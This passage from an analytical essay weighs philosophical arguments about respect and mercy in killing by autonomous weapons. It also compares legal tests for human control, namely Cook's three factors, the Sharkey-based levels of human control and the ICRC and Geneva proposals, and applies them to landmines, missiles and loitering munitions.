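The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the contrast with older weapons "illusory" in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016). An officer who orders a cruise missile strike on a barracks knows nothing about the clerk inside and has no more of a relationship with him than someone who sends out an autonomous weapon does. Gunners who shell a wood are in the same position. If the missing relationship makes autonomous weapons wrong, it makes cruise missiles and artillery wrong as well.

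The cruise missile is a strong counterexample to the demand for a personal relationship between attacker and victim, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody decides whom an autonomous weapon attacks. The officer who launches a cruise missile has chosen a particular building and can be asked why. A clerk who works there dies because of that choice. If a weapon searches a city for men who fit a description, nobody has chosen the particular man it attacks or the place where it finds him.

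One can reply that whoever sent the weapon decided that any man who fitted the description should die. The dispute is then about who does the killing. Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use, what respect requires becomes largely a matter of convention, though he thinks this is still enough to make a ban necessary.

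Boulanin and colleagues insist that autonomous weapons remain tools with no moral or legal responsibility, which helps keep commanders answerable for what the weapons do. But if the weapons are tools, the strongest form of Sparrow's argument fails, so critics who want to hold commanders responsible have to rely on the weaker, conventional form.

Conventions about respect can still matter. Burial customs vary between countries, but someone who knowingly breaks the local custom can insult the dead and their family. Likewise, if most people regard being killed by a machine as degrading, an army that kills this way anyway shows contempt. But conventions change, and if Bode and Huelss are right that practice shapes norms, years of regular use could weaken this one. The objection would then lose force even if nobody had answered it.

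Susanne Burri, another philosopher whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, denies that there is any disrespect. She compares the machine to a hunting lion, which is neither selfish nor inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her view reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison also leaves out the person who deployed the machine.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), concerns weapons that are evil in themselves. He points out that it is hard to define such weapons as those that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because whether a weapon fails in this way depends on where people use it. Even anti-personnel mines can protect a base when they are laid in a marked and fenced field. This strengthens the case for considering respect separately from accuracy.

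In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who cannot pass the resulting permission to attack on to a machine. This would be a difference in kind, though Purves and Jenkins had called the earlier contrast illusory. Their argument too depends on treating the machine as the attacker, since the officer who sends it is a human combatant and would have that permission.

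Critics also make a more practical argument, about mercy. Boulanin and colleagues note that a person may decide not to shoot even when the law would allow it, whereas a weapon that fires whenever its data match a description cannot. Markus Reisner, the Austrian colonel, made the same point in 2026 about the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. How much an army loses depends on the weapon it replaces. A howitzer crew firing at coordinates can't see the people it might spare, but a drone pilot watching live video can, and loses the chance to spare them if software chooses the target.

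In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow extends the discussion from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The wider scope matters because people can formally select every target and still leave much of the thinking to software, as the officers at Minab seem to have done.

### Drawing a legal line on a sliding scale

Leaving respect aside, the proposed differences are all matters of degree. This supports premise 2, but autonomous weapons may still need a special rule. Legislators often draw lines on continuous scales, as they do with speed limits, because the danger is much greater at one end. The law of war already has such lines, including the one-hour limit on drifting mines and the four-kilogram minimum in the cluster munitions treaty.

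Cook proposes that lawyers reviewing a weapon should weigh three factors. The first is the time between the operator's last chance to abort or divert the weapon and the last moment it could strike. The second is the area in which it may attack, including how many civilians are likely to be there. The third is its discernment, meaning how well it identifies a target and its surroundings. A weapon that scores badly on one or two factors has to score well on the rest. He applies the test to a landmine, the AIM-120 air-to-air missile and ACTUV, a planned crewless vessel for hunting submarines.

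| | Time without control | Area | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | No limit | A few feet each, but often many mines over a wide area | Cannot tell a soldier from a child or a goat |
| AIM-120 | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Made to follow the aircraft the pilot chose |
| ACTUV | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably limited to submarines |

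The missile does well on Cook's test, the landmine usually fails it, and ACTUV falls between them. Cook suggests that regular contact with an operator, a smaller patrol area or a narrower target description would improve ACTUV's score. He admits that states would exploit the grey area in his test, but replies that proportionality is equally vague and lawyers apply it anyway.

Cook gives no formula, but some simple arithmetic supports the idea of trading one factor against another. If d is the number of other objects per square kilometre, A the area searched and f the share of those objects that the seeker wrongly accepts, the expected number of false matches is

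W = d × A × f

A seeker with a tenth of the error rate could therefore search ten times the area for the same W.

The trade-off also ignores harm to civilians near a real target. If f is zero, W is zero over any area, so the trade-off would allow a perfect seeker to search a whole country, even though it could destroy a real enemy radar while children were walking past. Better discernment should therefore not justify unlimited time and area. Cook's factors also leave out the number of weapons released on one order.

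Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control rather than a single score. Users can restrict the weapon itself, for example by type of target, duration and area. They can restrict its surroundings, by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues do not expect limits on the weapon alone to be enough in most battles, and they think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether better technology will one day remove the need for such controls, but both sides accepted all three as a minimum.

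Amoroso and Tamburrini set a stricter default. Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they rank human control in five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

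Every weapon would have to meet one of the top two levels unless states had agreed an exception based on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, states might accept a human veto for purely defensive systems that shoot down missiles. The fifth level would be ruled out unless the time and area were so narrow that the choice of targets clearly traced back to a person.

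The ICRC's 2021 proposal, as Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and put limits on the others. Their own proposal differs from it most over weapons that no rule mentions. The ICRC would permit these within its limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each target unless states had agreed an exception.

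The table applies three of these tests to older weapons. Some entries are inferences from the tests, and those for Cook are rough because he assigns no weights.

| Weapon and use | Scharre: who selects? | Cook: under control? | Amoroso and Tamburrini: allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missiles fired at a line of tanks the crew has identified | Person | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx with an operator watching | Machine, under supervision | Probably | Yes, as an agreed exception |
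| Brimstone searching an area for any tank | Machine | Probably | No |
| Harpy searching for any radar of a kind | Machine | Doubtful | No |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Machine | Doubtful | No |

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the first and third rows. In their view, when a crew fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, each missile selects its own tank, but the order is so precise that the decision still belongs to the crew. When Brimstone searches an area marked on the map, they see a missing link between the crew's decision and the individual target. They cite the British restrictions in Afghanistan as a sign that even the missile's owners had doubts, although its radar was also poorly suited to finding insurgents in lorries.

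The chair's 2025 draft in Geneva came close to this middle view, since it would have limited the types of target and the duration and area of attacks without banning every weapon it covered. Negotiators who take this approach still have to choose numerical limits, and any limit will be partly arbitrary, because a weapon that searches for 61 minutes is hardly more dangerous than one that searches for 60. The delegates of 1907 faced the same problem with drifting mines and chose a limit of one hour.
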